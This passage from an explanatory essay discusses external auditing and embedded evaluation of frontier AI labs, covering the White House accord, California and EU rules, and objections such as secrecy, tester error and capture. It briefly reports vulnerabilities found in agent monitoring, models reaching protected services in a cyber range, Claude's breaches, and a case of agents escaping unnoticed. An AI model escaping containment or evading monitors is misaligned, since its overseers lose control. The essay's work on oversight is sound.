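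Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They propose periodic deep assessments, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated checks of whatever changes quickly. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, an audit that would once have stayed relevant for a year might now stay relevant for about six months.

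The paper is a proposal, and many of its contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. Grading audits would still be useful, because without a scale a company can report both a two-day visit and a six-month investigation as "external review".

### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and the law

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company instead of receiving selected data. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Jurkovic and colleagues conducted their review before this arrangement, with less access than Anthropic has since offered, and they expect future work to be done under different terms.

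Short embedded exercises have already produced results. After one METR researcher tested Anthropic's agent monitoring from the inside, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. In October, METR reported that the two had found a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders working from published catch rates could not have found these vulnerabilities. An evaluator on site can also ask why a set of logs is missing or speak to the engineer who dismissed an alert.

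An evaluator who can see everything inside a company but needs its permission to publish may help it improve its containment while giving the public no new evidence. If the evaluator's job also depended on the company inviting them back each year, the arrangement would resemble the one in Gujarat, where industrial plants paid for their own audits.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and other outlets reported. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would break no law by dismissing its auditor after a harsh report.

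California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding, but it doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Readers can therefore see which developers avoid outside testing, but they can't tell from these disclosures whether the testing was any good.

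The EU's code of practice goes further by committing developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Under the AI Act itself, the EU's AI Office can also evaluate models without the developer's invitation, or appoint independent experts to do so.

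American state requirements may not last. A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden a significant part of state law. thezvi considered some of its provisions good but judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, largely because of how much state law it would have replaced.

### Objections to outside testing

Cost is probably the weakest objection to outside testing. A typical run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost only hundreds of dollars, although the network took months to build. METR's $71 million is about one seven-thousandth of the $500 billion in computing deals that Calvin attributes to Anthropic. Outside assessments also take up developers' staff time, and METR thanked employees at all four companies for their substantial effort on its pilot. That effort should fall as companies and testers agree on standard procedures.

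The need for secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because every tester that holds a developer's confidential information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Company boards, and sometimes regulators, could then receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted one. The public version of a report on containment could still include the numbers of runs, failures and missed alerts without revealing how a model works.

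Expertise is scarce, and METR took on a large share of the work in 2026. It assessed four companies, reviewed several Anthropic reports, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, agreed to investigate Claude's breaches, and was in talks to review AISI's incident. A mistaken assumption shared by METR's staff could affect all of this work. Under the EU's code, a shortage of evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing.

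Skilled testers also make mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had misconfigured a router in Zero Energy in its December test, so the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Independence gives a tester less reason to distort a result, but it doesn't prevent errors in the set-up. AISI disclosed this error, as it had disclosed the misconfigured prompts in July, so others can allow for both. If a second team repeated the most important tests, it would catch more such errors, but this would require even more experts.

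Heavy workloads are a particular problem when testers find nothing, because a short search that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety. Publishing the hours spent and the number of attempts would let readers judge how thorough the search was. Testers can also save effort by focusing on uncertain results. AISI has released a tool that stops collecting data once an estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for less certain ones. Developers could help by giving testers access well before a release date, which would be a burden mainly for companies rushing to release.

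The most serious of these objections is capture, in which testers come to serve the companies they test. One commenter on METR's summary of its four-company assessment wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's own account of its judgement calls partly supports this.

METR's record with Anthropic is more reassuring. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's public *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the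 company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic kept giving METR access after the first disagreement, which suggests that testers don't always lose access when they criticize a developer.

A company may find it easier to accept disagreement about whether an argument is adequate than a finding that its agents escaped and its staff ignored the alert. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would protect testers who report such findings, but it requires several qualified organisations. Paying testers from a common fund and guaranteeing publication in standard terms could protect them even if only one organisation were qualified. Both measures could be in place before the next generation of testers finishes training.
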